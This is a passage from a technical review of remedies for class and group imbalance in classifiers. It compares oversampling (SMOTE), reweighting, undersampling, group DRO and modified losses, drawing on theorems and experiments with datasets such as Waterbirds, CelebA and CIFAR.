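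A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and assigns each box a class. In an example from mammography data, three minority samples lay inside a majority-class box. When the researchers repeated those samples, the tree cut a tiny box around each one and classified all three correctly. But it still assigned the space between and around them to the majority class, so it would mislabel a new minority case nearby. Giving a sample a weight of three has the same effect on the training loss as including three copies of it, so reweighting can fail in the same way.

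Their alternative, SMOTE, makes new minority samples by interpolation. It takes a minority sample $x_i$, picks one of its five nearest minority neighbours $x_j$ at random, and places a new sample somewhere on the line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

SMOTE's new samples partly fill the gaps between existing minority samples, so the decision tree draws larger boxes around the minority class. Chawla and colleagues tested this on mammography data with 10,923 majority and 260 minority samples, enlarging the minority class by between 100% and 500%. At the higher levels, repeating minority samples produced much larger trees than SMOTE did and recognised fewer minority cases. They also reported that SMOTE combined with undersampling could do better than weighting the classes by changing the loss ratios or class priors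 of standard classifiers.

In *Class imbalances versus small disjuncts*, Jo and Japkowicz (2004) located the problem within classes. Many classifiers amount to a list of alternative rules, such as "long ears on sand, or a grey coat in a stable". Each rule is a disjunct, and a small disjunct covers few training samples. Weiss studied thirty datasets in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning* and reported that small disjuncts had a much higher error rate than large ones and caused many, if not most, classification errors.

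Class weights don't correct this kind of imbalance. If 47 of the 50 donkeys were photographed on beaches and three in stables, a class weight of 19 would apply to both groups, and the stable photographs would still make up only 6% of the donkeys' total weight. A developer who noticed this could make "donkeys in stables" a separate group and give it a larger weight. Advocates of reweighting can fairly point to this option, but it relies on three photographs to represent every stable, and it fails if the training set has no photographs of donkeys in stables.

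A point that SMOTE creates between two images of donkeys on beaches is unlikely to resemble a donkey in snow. *Oversampling for Imbalanced Learning Based on K-Means and SMOTE* (2017) points out that the method tends to add samples where there are already many and to leave sparse areas sparse. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) cite a proof that, with default settings, SMOTE's output approaches copies of the original samples as the number of original samples grows, and that it produces very few samples near the edge of the minority class's support. They also cite work on high-dimensional data in which SMOTE reduced the variability of the samples and increased the correlation between them, which the design effect penalises.

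The same survey tested how much of SMOTE's benefit comes from the new samples. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of the combinations of dataset and classifier when measured by the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes. It beat no resampling in only 49.7% when measured by the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. With two strong classifiers, tuning the threshold for predicting the rare class beat SMOTE on the geometric mean, and class weights did about as well as SMOTE on all four measures in the comparison.

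Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from changing the balance between the classes, which a developer can do without new samples. These results come from tabular data and are evidence against interpolation as a source of variety. They don't show that variety is unnecessary, because SMOTE adds so little of it.

### Group gaps in networks that fit their training data

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, make a related argument for deep networks. They divide a group's expected error into three parts. Noise is disagreement in the labels, bias is the error of the typical prediction across many possible training sets, and variance is the extra error from depending on one particular training set. Most image datasets give each picture one label, so they set the noise to zero. Their networks also fit the training data almost perfectly, so they take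 the bias to be near zero as well. The difference in error between groups $A$ and $B$ is then approximately

$$|V_A - V_B|$$

where $V$ is the variance term. Variance usually falls as a training set becomes larger and more diverse, so they recommend gathering more data for the worst group.

The argument from low training error to low bias is doubtful when the training data contain a spurious correlation. A network can reach zero training error on Waterbirds and still misclassify new photographs of waterbirds in forests. If it makes the same kind of mistake when trained on another sample with the same 95% correlation, the mistake is bias by the definition above. The argument is more convincing for groups that are small or hard to learn than for groups that contradict a shortcut.

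Their experiments used CelebA, with gender as the group and results averaged over 13 labels. All the existing fairness methods they tried, including oversampling, lowered accuracy on the worse-off group. Only their own method, which generates new faces by interpolating between the internal codes of existing ones, raised it. This doesn't contradict the large gains from group DRO and fixed weights on CelebA, because those came from a task whose groups combine gender with hair colour, where blond men are rare and don't fit the usual link between the two.

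Zietlow and colleagues also ran a version with four groups, defined by gender and the target label together, and 32 different labels.

| Mean worst-group accuracy (%) | 10,000 training images | 160,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2 | 61.7 |
| Generated images, no target group | 63.5 | 61.8 |
| Generated images for the worst group | 64.4 | 68.1 |

Generating faces for all groups gained 1.4 points with 10,000 images but almost nothing with 160,000. At the larger size, nearly all of the improvement came from targeting the new faces at the group that did worst on held-out data. Targeting changes both that group's share of the training samples and the variety of its samples. The table doesn't include a version that repeats real images of the worst group, so it can't separate the two effects.

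### A limit set by the minority samples

In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) proved limits on what any algorithm can achieve with the samples it already has.

In this deliberately simple setting, each input $x$ is a number between 0 and 1, and each label is $+1$ or $-1$. The learner gets $n_{\text{maj}}$ samples from a majority group and $n_{\text{min}}$ from a minority group, with each sample's group identified. The two groups are equally common in the test data. Excess risk is the learner's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. The minimax excess risk is the lowest excess risk that any learner can guarantee across all problems in a given class, and the theorems give lower bounds on it. The learner may assume only that the relevant probabilities are smooth, meaning that they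 differ between any two inputs by no more than the distance between those inputs.

The first theorem covers label shift, where the two groups are the two classes. For any learner, the worst-case excess risk is at least

$$\frac{1}{600\; n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}}$$

The number of majority samples does not appear. With unlimited majority samples, the learner would know exactly how often each input occurs in the majority class. But to choose a label, it has to compare that frequency with the input's frequency in the minority class, which it can estimate only from $n_{\text{min}}$ samples.

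The proof uses a family of problems that are hard to tell apart. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into $K$ intervals, and within each one a class is either evenly spread or slightly more common on one side, by at most $1/(4K)$. With 1,000 minority samples and ten intervals, each interval gets about 100 samples, and the density departs from an even spread by no more than 2.5%. A hundred samples are too few to reveal such a small tilt, so any learner will often guess wrong. Adding samples doesn't remove the difficulty, because problems with more intervals and smaller tilts are then just as hard to tell apart. If $K$ grows in proportion to $n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$, the evidence per interval stays about constant while the error from wrong guesses falls only as $1/K$, which gives the exponent of one third.

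In the second theorem, which covers group-covariate shift, the groups contain different inputs but have the same relation between input and label. The result depends on the overlap $\tau$, which is 1 when the two groups have the same distribution of inputs and 0 when they have no inputs in common. More precisely, $\tau$ is one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. The excess risk in the worst case is at least

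$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\text{min}}(2-\tau) + n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}$$

The hard problems in this proof put most of the minority group in the right half of the line and most of the majority group in the left half. The sum in brackets is proportional to the total number of samples from both groups that fall in the right half.

Take 100 minority and 10,000 majority samples. The value of adding more then depends on the overlap:

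| Fall in the lower bound | 100 more minority samples | 10,000 more majority samples |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap 0.001 | 20.0% | 1.5% |
| Overlap 0.5 | 1.0% | 20.2% |

The reversal is partly because the second column adds a hundred times as many samples as the first. A minority sample always counts for more than a majority sample, by a factor of $(2-\tau)/\tau$, which is 1,999 at an overlap of 0.001 and still 3 at an overlap of 0.5. Majority samples begin to matter when $\tau$ is large compared with $n_{\text{min}}/n_{\text{maj}}$, which is 0.01 here. Chatterji and colleagues think high overlap is unlikely in real datasets, but they don't measure it.

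They also show that a simple method reaches these limits. It undersamples the majority group, divides the line into about $n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$ bins, and predicts the most common label in each bin. With $K$ bins, ignoring differences within each bin adds an error of about $1/K$, and having few samples per bin adds about $\sqrt{K/n_{\text{min}}}$. The two errors are about equal at $K = n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$, where the total excess risk is at most a constant times $n_{\text{min}}^{-1/3}$. Under label shift, and under group shift with little overlap, this matches the lower bound except for the constant. With an overlap of 0.5 in the example above, the upper and lower bounds differ by a further factor of about 3.7, so discarding majority samples may be wasteful there.

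Both sides can use this result. It helps explain why undersampling competes so well with more elaborate methods, as Idrissi and colleagues found. It also means that once a developer has balanced the groups, further progress requires more minority samples or assumptions stronger than smoothness.

### Adding cats or adding dogs

Chatterji and colleagues tested the prediction about label shift on cat and dog images from CIFAR-10. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, using 80% for training and the rest for validation. They then added more dogs, more cats, or both in the original five-to-one ratio. The test set had 1,000 of each animal. They trained convolutional networks from random starting values with losses that already gave dogs more weight, and averaged the results over five runs.

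Adding only dogs raised test accuracy by about 6 points, while adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both was less than 2 points better than adding only dogs. The pattern was similar for two weighted losses, group DRO, and another loss designed to help the worst group, so it doesn't seem to depend on the reweighting method.

This is good evidence that weights could not make up for the missing dogs. It is weaker evidence about variety, because adding dogs changed their number, share and variety at once. A test of variety alone would keep the number of dog photographs fixed and compare, for example, many photographs of a few dogs with a few photographs each of many dogs.

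### What the theorems leave open

The theorems also assume that samples are drawn independently. A hundred independent draws from all donkeys would include some in snow and some indoors, in roughly the right proportions, so a larger independent sample is automatically more varied. A hundred more photographs of the same five beaches are not independent draws from that population, so the theorems don't apply to them. A rough heuristic, which Chatterji and colleagues do not prove, is to put the effective number of donkeys into the label-shift bound. Replacing 50 with six roughly doubles the bound. The theorems directly support collecting more minority samples, but they support collecting more varied samples only through the assumption of independence.

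The bounds are also very small. With 100 minority samples, the label-shift bound guarantees an excess error of only 0.036 percentage points, so it is useful for judging how fast the error can fall, but not how large it is.

Using a single number as the input also matters. For smooth problems with $d$ input features, the standard rate is $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. Doubling the minority samples lowers this by 21% with one feature but by less than 6% with ten. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so at this rate a few thousand extra dogs should make no visible difference, yet they made a difference of about 6 points. Real images are evidently far from the worst case, and networks use structure in them that the theorems leave out.

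There is direct evidence that exploiting the structure of a shift can make up for some of the missing samples. Chatterji and colleagues list published results for a version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, in which some classes have a tenth as many images as others. Undersampling reached 53.1% accuracy. The best method reached 59.5% without extra images, by requiring the network to separate rare classes by a wider margin. MultiNLI is another exception, since group DRO beat undersampling there. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that, in general, an algorithm can beat undersampling only if it exploits the particular structure of a shift.

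### When a model can go beyond its samples

Advocates of reweighting can build on this point, because how much two groups overlap depends on how the model represents its inputs. Photographs of waterbirds on water and on land have almost nothing in common when compared pixel by pixel. But if a network's features described only the bird, the two groups would have similar representations, and the many waterbirds on water would be informative about the few on land. Last-layer retraining relies on this, and Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with grey backgrounds suggests that it can work, at least in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

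If the training set includes both horses and donkeys on beaches, the network has to learn what distinguishes them there. If it computes the same features in snow, it could use them to tell the animals apart there too, so the training set might not need photographs of donkeys in snow.

But having the right features isn't always enough, because the classifier also has to ignore the snow. Suppose a network detects donkeys and scenes perfectly, adds a score for each, and predicts "donkey" when the total is above zero. Here are two possible sets of scores:

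| | Donkey features | Beach | Snow | Indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Model B | +4 | −2 | −6 | −6 |

Model A gives every donkey a total of +2 and every horse −2, so it classifies every animal correctly. Model B gives the same totals on beaches but gives a donkey in snow −2, which misclassifies it as a horse. All the training animals in snow are horses, so both models classify the whole training set correctly. The usual logistic loss is lower for model B because it gives the horses in snow more negative totals. Its loss on each of them is 0.002, compared with 0.127 for model A. Giving donkeys more weight doesn't help, because the two models have the same loss on every donkey in the training set.

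A developer could use a strong penalty on large scores to favour model A, which builds in the assumption that scenes should matter little. That assumption is an example of the extra structure that the theorems leave out. The penalty works if the assumption is true, but the developer can't confirm that from the 50 donkeys on beaches.

A single photograph of a donkey in snow would provide some evidence, because its loss would be 2.0 higher under model B than under model A. That difference would cancel model B's advantage on 16 photographs of horses in snow, or on about 305 if the donkey photograph had a weight of 19.

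## Whether weights change what a network learns once it fits all its training data

The comparison of the two donkey models used fixed scores, so a weight of 19 made a lasting difference. In a real network, the scores keep growing during training. Once the network classifies every training sample correctly, the weights' influence can fade until the result is much the same as without them. This can happen even when the training set covers every kind of case the model will be used on, so it is a separate problem from missing variation.

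### Why the weights drop out

Label one class $+1$ and the other $-1$, and let the model predict $+1$ when its score $f(x)$ is above zero. The margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows with the model's confidence. The exponential loss is $e^{-m}$. The cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classifiers, behaves almost identically at large margins. Multiplying the loss by a weight $w$ gives

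$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

so a weight of 20 has the same effect as subtracting $\log 20 \approx 3$ from the margin. That is a lot when the margin is 2 and almost nothing when it is 200.

Margins can grow without limit if the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters classifies every training sample correctly. Take a linear classifier with score $\theta \cdot x$. Once it separates the data, doubling $\theta$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps making $\theta$ longer. The predictions depend only on its direction. Write $\theta = Ru$, where $R$ is the length and $u$ is a direction of length 1, and let $\gamma_i = y_i\,u \cdot x_i$ be the margin of sample $i$ per unit of length. The weighted loss is then

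$$\sum_i w_i\,e^{-R\gamma_i} = \sum_i e^{-R\left(\gamma_i - \frac{\log w_i}{R}\right)}$$

As $R$ grows, the shift $\log w_i / R$ goes to zero for any positive weight, and the samples with the smallest $\gamma_i$ dominate the sum. The best direction therefore tends to the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible:

$$u_{\text{MM}} = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\; \min_i\; y_i\,u \cdot x_i$$

This is the maximum-margin classifier, and its formula contains no weights. Suppose a classifier has to choose between two directions, and that these are the smallest margins in each group:

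| | Majority sample | Minority sample |
|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Direction B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Direction A's smallest margin is 0.5, larger than direction B's 0.4. If the minority sample has a weight of 20, direction B has the lower loss until $R$ reaches about 30, after which direction A does. Without the weight, this switch happens when $R$ is about 3, so the weight delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

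Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give an even simpler explanation. Weighting an example by 20 is like including it 20 times, and because all the copies lie at the same point, the boundary with the largest margin doesn't move.

### How slowly the effect fades

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed that the effect of weights fades in real networks. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, with class weights in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and measured the share of test images it classified as dogs. Early in training, this share depended on the weights, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) the two had no clear correlation. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a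 test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some noise, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the weights seem to have made little difference.

Byrd and Lipton also tested noisy labels and imbalanced classes, because the weights may have had nothing to correct when the labels were clear and the classes balanced. They flipped 5% of the training labels, and the weights still had surprisingly little effect. They also removed images from one class and gave the other a correspondingly lower weight, but this did not balance the predictions.

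A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This fits the derivation, because the penalty limits $R$ and dropout doesn't. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also restored some of the effect in a residual network, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton could not determine.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later proved that the weights don't change the final direction of a linear classifier trained on separable data. Their bound on the remaining distance from that direction shrinks as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Weights can therefore matter for a long time in practice. If the data are not separable, they matter permanently, because the classifier has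 to make some errors and the weights influence which ones.

### Why larger networks can do worse on small groups

A reweighted network ends up like an unweighted one because the effect of the weights fades, but this doesn't explain why that network fails on minority groups. The maximum-margin classifier for Waterbirds could have relied on the bird. Sagawa and colleagues looked for the reason in their work on overparameterisation, which means using far more parameters than a model needs to fit its training data.

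Experiments with group weights compared models of increasing size. On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet10 had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Versions wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the models were linear classifiers trained on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with only 90 combinations, while models that fitted all the training data had at least 42.4%.

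They explain this by arguing that a model has to memorise every training sample its main rule gets wrong, and that training favours rules that need less memorising. In Waterbirds, the background rule is wrong on 240 of the 4,795 training photographs. Suppose bird features are harder to read, and a rule based on them is wrong on 10% of the photographs, or about 480. The background rule then needs half as much memorising, even though it is useless for the minority groups. Undersampling makes the bird rule the one that needs less memorising, because among the 224 photographs that remain, the background rule is wrong on 112 and the bird rule on about 22.

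Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that the model can use to memorise samples. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the shortest parameter vector $\theta$ that gives every training sample a margin of at least 1. Each memorised sample makes $\theta$ longer. The squared length of $\theta$ needs to grow only with the number of minority samples if the model relies on the spurious feature, but grows with the total number of samples if it relies on a noisy core feature.

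With enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. A weighted model without noise features can keep this error below a quarter. But the theorem assumes that the spurious feature has very little noise and that at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training samples belong to the majority groups, whereas the majority share in Waterbirds is only 95%.

The simulations are less extreme. With a 90% majority, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at around 55%. With balanced groups, large models did better than small ones, so size alone isn't the cause. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses unweighted training and proves that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on test data that resemble the training data, which helps explain why the problem is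 so hard to detect from average accuracy.

### A proof that covers changing weights

Group DRO changes its weights during training, so a proof for fixed weights doesn't cover it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the argument to any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training samples and takes a step to lower the weighted loss. For a linear model with squared loss, each step is

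$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\left(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\right) x_i$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of sample $i$ at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Every step adds some multiple of each training input $x_i$ to the parameters, and the weights affect only how large the multiples are. The total change therefore always stays within the $n$-dimensional space that the $n$ training inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all $n$ labels. A method that brings the training error to zero must end there, whatever weights it used on the way.

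Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all led a linear model to the same parameters. A small penalty on the parameters did not change this. With a penalty 100 times as large, the three methods reached different parameters, but the training loss no longer went to zero.

They prove similar results for very wide neural networks. With squared loss, the gap between the predictions of a reweighted network and an ordinary one goes to zero as the width grows. If a regularised network has a training loss below $\epsilon$, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in the limit of large width. Regularisation must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the weights can matter. For cross-entropy loss, they prove convergence to the maximum-margin classifier for linear models, and a weaker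 result for wide networks with a small penalty.

The proofs have four main assumptions:

- The model is linear, or it is a fully connected network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model throughout training.
- Training continues for as long as it takes to converge, with sufficiently small steps.
- The training inputs, or the corresponding gradients in a wide network, are linearly independent.
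- In the results without regularisation, each sample's weight settles at a value above zero.

The first assumption is a serious limitation because real networks can change their features a great deal during training. The second excludes early stopping, which Zhai and colleagues acknowledge can help on some easy tasks. They argue that it does not help significantly in real applications, and cite two benchmark studies. But those studies include domain shifts, which weights can't correct, so poor results there are weak evidence about whether the effect of weights fades during training.

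### Repairs that use the same samples

Early stopping works because it ends training while $R$ is still small enough for a weight to affect what the network learns, and a strong penalty works because it keeps $R$ small. Group DRO's results on the standard datasets depended on early stopping or a strong penalty. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to the shift the weight is meant to correct. A developer has to find a suitable strength by trial and error on validation data.

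Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. They blame the fading on the exponential tail of cross-entropy, and replace it at large margins with a loss that falls as $1/m^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, a weighted sample has the loss

$$\frac{w}{m} = \frac{1}{m/w}$$

so a weight of 20 now divides the margin by 20 instead of subtracting 3 from it, and the effect is just as strong at a margin of 200 as at 2. In the example with two directions, the weighted loss is $41.7/R$ for direction A and $27.5/R$ for direction B, so B is better at every length.

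Under their theory, weights should also be much larger than usual. If one class has $\tau$ times as many samples as the other, the standard weight is $\tau$, but they prove good accuracy for weights of around $\tau^3$. At a ratio of 10 to 1, that means a weight of about 1,000. In very high dimensions the samples are nearly orthogonal, so each sample's margin $m$ comes mainly from its own pull on the parameters. For a sample with weight $w$, that pull is proportional to $w/m^2$, the slope of the weighted loss. Since $m$ is then roughly proportional to $w/m^2$, both the margin and the pull grow as $w^{1/3}$, and a minority sample needs a weight of $\tau^3$ to pull $\tau$ times as hard. In the same setting, with a large enough imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth. The proof covers only linear classifiers on two well-separated clusters.

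They also trained neural networks past the point of fitting all their training data. One dataset was a 2% sample of CelebA, and the other had ten times as many cats as dogs. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets, and the last row gives the results when they stopped training early.

| Test accuracy (%) | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial tail | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial tail |
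|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 79.6 | 78.5 | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Standard weights | 79.3 | 80.7 | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| Weights raised to a power | 78.7 | 82.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 |
| Standard weights, early stopping | 84.9 | 84.0 | 62.5 | 63.4 |

Weights did not help the fully trained networks that used cross-entropy, but they improved results with the polynomial loss by 4.2 and 6.6 points. This supports the theory about tails. The weighted polynomial loss is less impressive as a practical remedy, since early stopping with ordinary cross-entropy did better on CelebA and about as well on cats and dogs. With more tuning, the polynomial loss reached 67.3% on cats and dogs.

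Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail but scale the margin differently for each group. Their vector-scaling (VS) loss is

$$\omega_g \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_g}\,e^{-\Delta_g m}\right) \;\approx\; e^{-(\Delta_g m \,-\, \iota_g \,-\, \log \omega_g)} \quad \text{for large } m$$

The weight $\omega_g$ and the constant $\iota_g$ only shift the margin, so they drop out as before. The factor $\Delta_g$ multiplies the margin, so its effect remains. A group with half the $\Delta_g$ of another needs twice the margin to reach the same loss. Kini and colleagues prove that with such factors for the two classes, a linear classifier converges to a version of the maximum-margin solution in which the classes' margins have the ratio the developer chose.

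At the start of training, when all scores are zero, a small factor $\Delta_g$ shrinks the group's gradient, just as a low weight would, so it harms the group it is supposed to help. The loss also includes the constant $\iota_g$ because it can compensate for this.

Kini and colleagues tested these terms on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet50. $\Delta_g$ for the smallest group was about 0.29 times its value for the largest, which corresponds to a margin about 3.5 times as large. They trained for 300 epochs and measured worst-group accuracy at the end.

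| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | Alone | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Constants $\iota_g$ only | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Factors $\Delta_g$ only | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| VS loss | 76.7 | 78.9 |

The constants made a difference no larger than the variation between runs, as the theorem predicts, while the factors gained about 7 points. Group DRO also gained about 7 points over plain cross-entropy, even after 300 epochs. Zhai and colleagues' theorems concern the limit of very long training, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it shows that the limit can be a poor guide to networks trained in practice. All eight figures are well below the 91.4% that group DRO reached with tuned regularisation and the adjustment for group size.

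The theorems also don't cover undersampling, because discarding a sample gives it a weight of zero, which the proofs exclude. A discarded sample no longer constrains the margin, so the boundary can move. When Sagawa and colleagues undersampled CelebA, increasing network size lowered the worst-group error instead of raising it. A large network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with weights on all of them. Their average errors were nearly equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

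Wang and colleagues' CelebA sample is a more extreme case, because its smallest group has only 33 images and undersampling leaves 132 in total. Undersampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 43.1% for ordinary training on all 3,255 images, 53.3% for the polynomial loss and 66.5% for the polynomial loss with group DRO. The undersampling estimate is rough, with a standard error of 8.6 points, and it comes from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

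### What follows for the choice of remedy

None of these repairs adds training samples. If a network fits its training data perfectly but still fails on a small group with a large weight, the failure alone doesn't show that the group needs more diverse samples, because the weight may no longer have an effect. A developer would first have to try undersampling, early stopping or one of the modified losses on the same data. The experiments also can't show that existing samples are enough in general, since their test images come from the same sources as the training images.

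New samples can change what the network learns in this theory even when weights can't. In the theorems of Zhai and colleagues, the outcome depends only on the training samples and the starting parameters, which is why they list data augmentation and pretraining first among the possible ways forward. Duplicating a photograph of a waterbird in a forest doesn't move the maximum-margin boundary, but adding a new photograph does if it falls on the wrong side of the boundary or inside the current margin. The new photograph doesn't have to show a new kind of scene, so even here an improvement from extra photographs doesn't prove that the old ones lacked variety.

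Whether weights affect a large pretrained model's predictions depends largely on how long it is fine-tuned. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and at that point the weights still influenced its predictions, so theorems about the end of training have little bearing on such a model. A developer who trains for much longer can't count on the weights keeping their influence. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* treats this loss of influence as a problem for overparameterised networks, and gives it as one reason for reweighting only the final layer.

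## How the number and share of each group's samples affect accuracy

A developer who is still collecting data can choose how many samples come from each group. Collecting more samples from a rare group changes the groups' shares, while reweighting imitates such a change in an existing training set. Evidence about the best shares is therefore relevant to both remedies.

### The price of correcting shares with weights

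Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, compared the two options in theory. Suppose a developer draws $n$ samples, a share $\alpha_g$ of them from group $g$, and gives each sample of that group the weight $w_g$. For a given model, the weighted average loss has variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_g \alpha_g\, w_g^2\, v_g$$

where $v_g$ is the variance of the loss within group $g$. The expected value depends only on the products $\alpha_g w_g$, so a developer can give a group more influence through its share or through its weight. Rolf and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when $w_g$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{v_g}$. If the loss varies equally in every group, the best weights are all the same, and the shares alone should set each group's influence.

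Take two groups that should count equally, and a budget of 1,000 samples. With 500 from each, no weights are necessary. With 900 and 100, the weights have to be 0.56 and 5, and the variance is 2.8 times as large, as if the developer had only 360 samples. If the loss in one group has twice the standard deviation, the best split is 667 from that group and 333 from the other, with weights of 0.75 and 1.5. (Jerzy Neyman published the same rule for surveys in 1934.)

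This result applies to measuring the loss of a fixed model. A trained model depends on the data used to train it, so lower variance in the loss estimate doesn't guarantee a better model.

### A scaling law for each group's error

To predict accuracy, Rolf and colleagues assume that the error on group $g$ follows a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as the training set grows:

$$\text{risk}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

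The first term depends on $n_g$, the number of samples from the group itself, and $\sigma_g^2$ measures how much the group's error depends on having its own samples. The second term depends on the total number of samples, $n$, because samples from other groups also help reduce the error. The exponents $p$ and $q$ determine how fast the two terms shrink. The last term, $\delta_g$, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects.

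Suppose a linear regression predicts blood pressure from age at two clinics. Blood pressure rises with age at the same rate in both, but one clinic's device reads a few points too high. Patients from either clinic help to estimate the effect of age, but only patients from the clinic with the faulty device help to estimate its offset. Estimating the offset contributes an error proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of patients from that clinic.

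What share should a small group get if the aim is the lowest average error in the whole population? Let $\gamma_g$ be the group's share of the population. For a fixed total $n$, only the first term depends on the split, so the developer minimises $\sum_g \gamma_g \sigma_g^2 (\alpha_g n)^{-p}$. At the best split, moving one sample between groups makes no difference, which gives

$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

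For a group that makes up 10% of the population, with equal $\sigma$ and $p = 1$, the exponent is one half. The best share is $\sqrt{0.1}/(\sqrt{0.1}+\sqrt{0.9}) = 25\%$. With 1,000 samples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the first term has these values:

| Minority share of the sample | Minority error | Majority error | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |
| 25% | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 |
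| 50% | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

A sample that mirrors the population is therefore not the best even for average error, since the hundredth minority sample improves the model more than the nine-hundredth majority sample. A balanced sample has the lowest worst-group error here, but its average error is no better than a proportional sample's. The best share for each group also depends heavily on $p$. At $p = 0.1$, it is only about 12% for the 10% group.

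### Changing the shares in five datasets

Rolf and colleagues then varied the shares of two groups from 0 to 100% while keeping the total fixed, with ten trials for each setting. The datasets were:

- CIFAR-4, a set of small pictures in which the model decides whether a bird, plane, horse or car moves by air or land, with animals and vehicles as groups.
- ISIC, photographs of skin lesions, grouped by whether the patient is at least 55.
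- Goodreads, book reviews from which the model predicts a rating, grouped by genre (history or fantasy).
- Mooc, records of online students from which the model predicts who earns a certificate, grouped by education.
- Adult, census records from which the model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, grouped by sex.

Average error rose sharply on CIFAR-4 when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and on ISIC when older patients made up less than 20%. Outside these ranges, average error changed little, although each group's error could change a lot. A developer can therefore often reduce one group's error considerably while raising the average only slightly.

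Weighting and group DRO helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training set. They helped less than choosing good group shares did, and they added little once the shares were good. On the two image datasets, group DRO improved group accuracy more than fixed weights did. Fixed weights had little effect on Mooc and Adult and increased the error on Goodreads.

This comparison is evidence against the strong claim for reweighting. Rolf and colleagues even gave the weighted methods an advantage by letting their settings vary with the group shares while using a single setting for ordinary training. But the better allocations raised both the number and the variety of the small group's samples, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

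The fitted scaling laws help explain why the datasets behaved so differently. On CIFAR-4, $p$ was about 0.5 and the second term was nearly zero, so doubling the number of animal pictures lowers the first term for animals by 28%, and adding vehicle pictures hardly matters. On Goodreads, doubling the number of fantasy reviews lowers the first term for that genre by little more than 1%, while doubling the total number of reviews lowers the second term by almost a quarter. The model apparently learns much the same thing from reviews of either genre.

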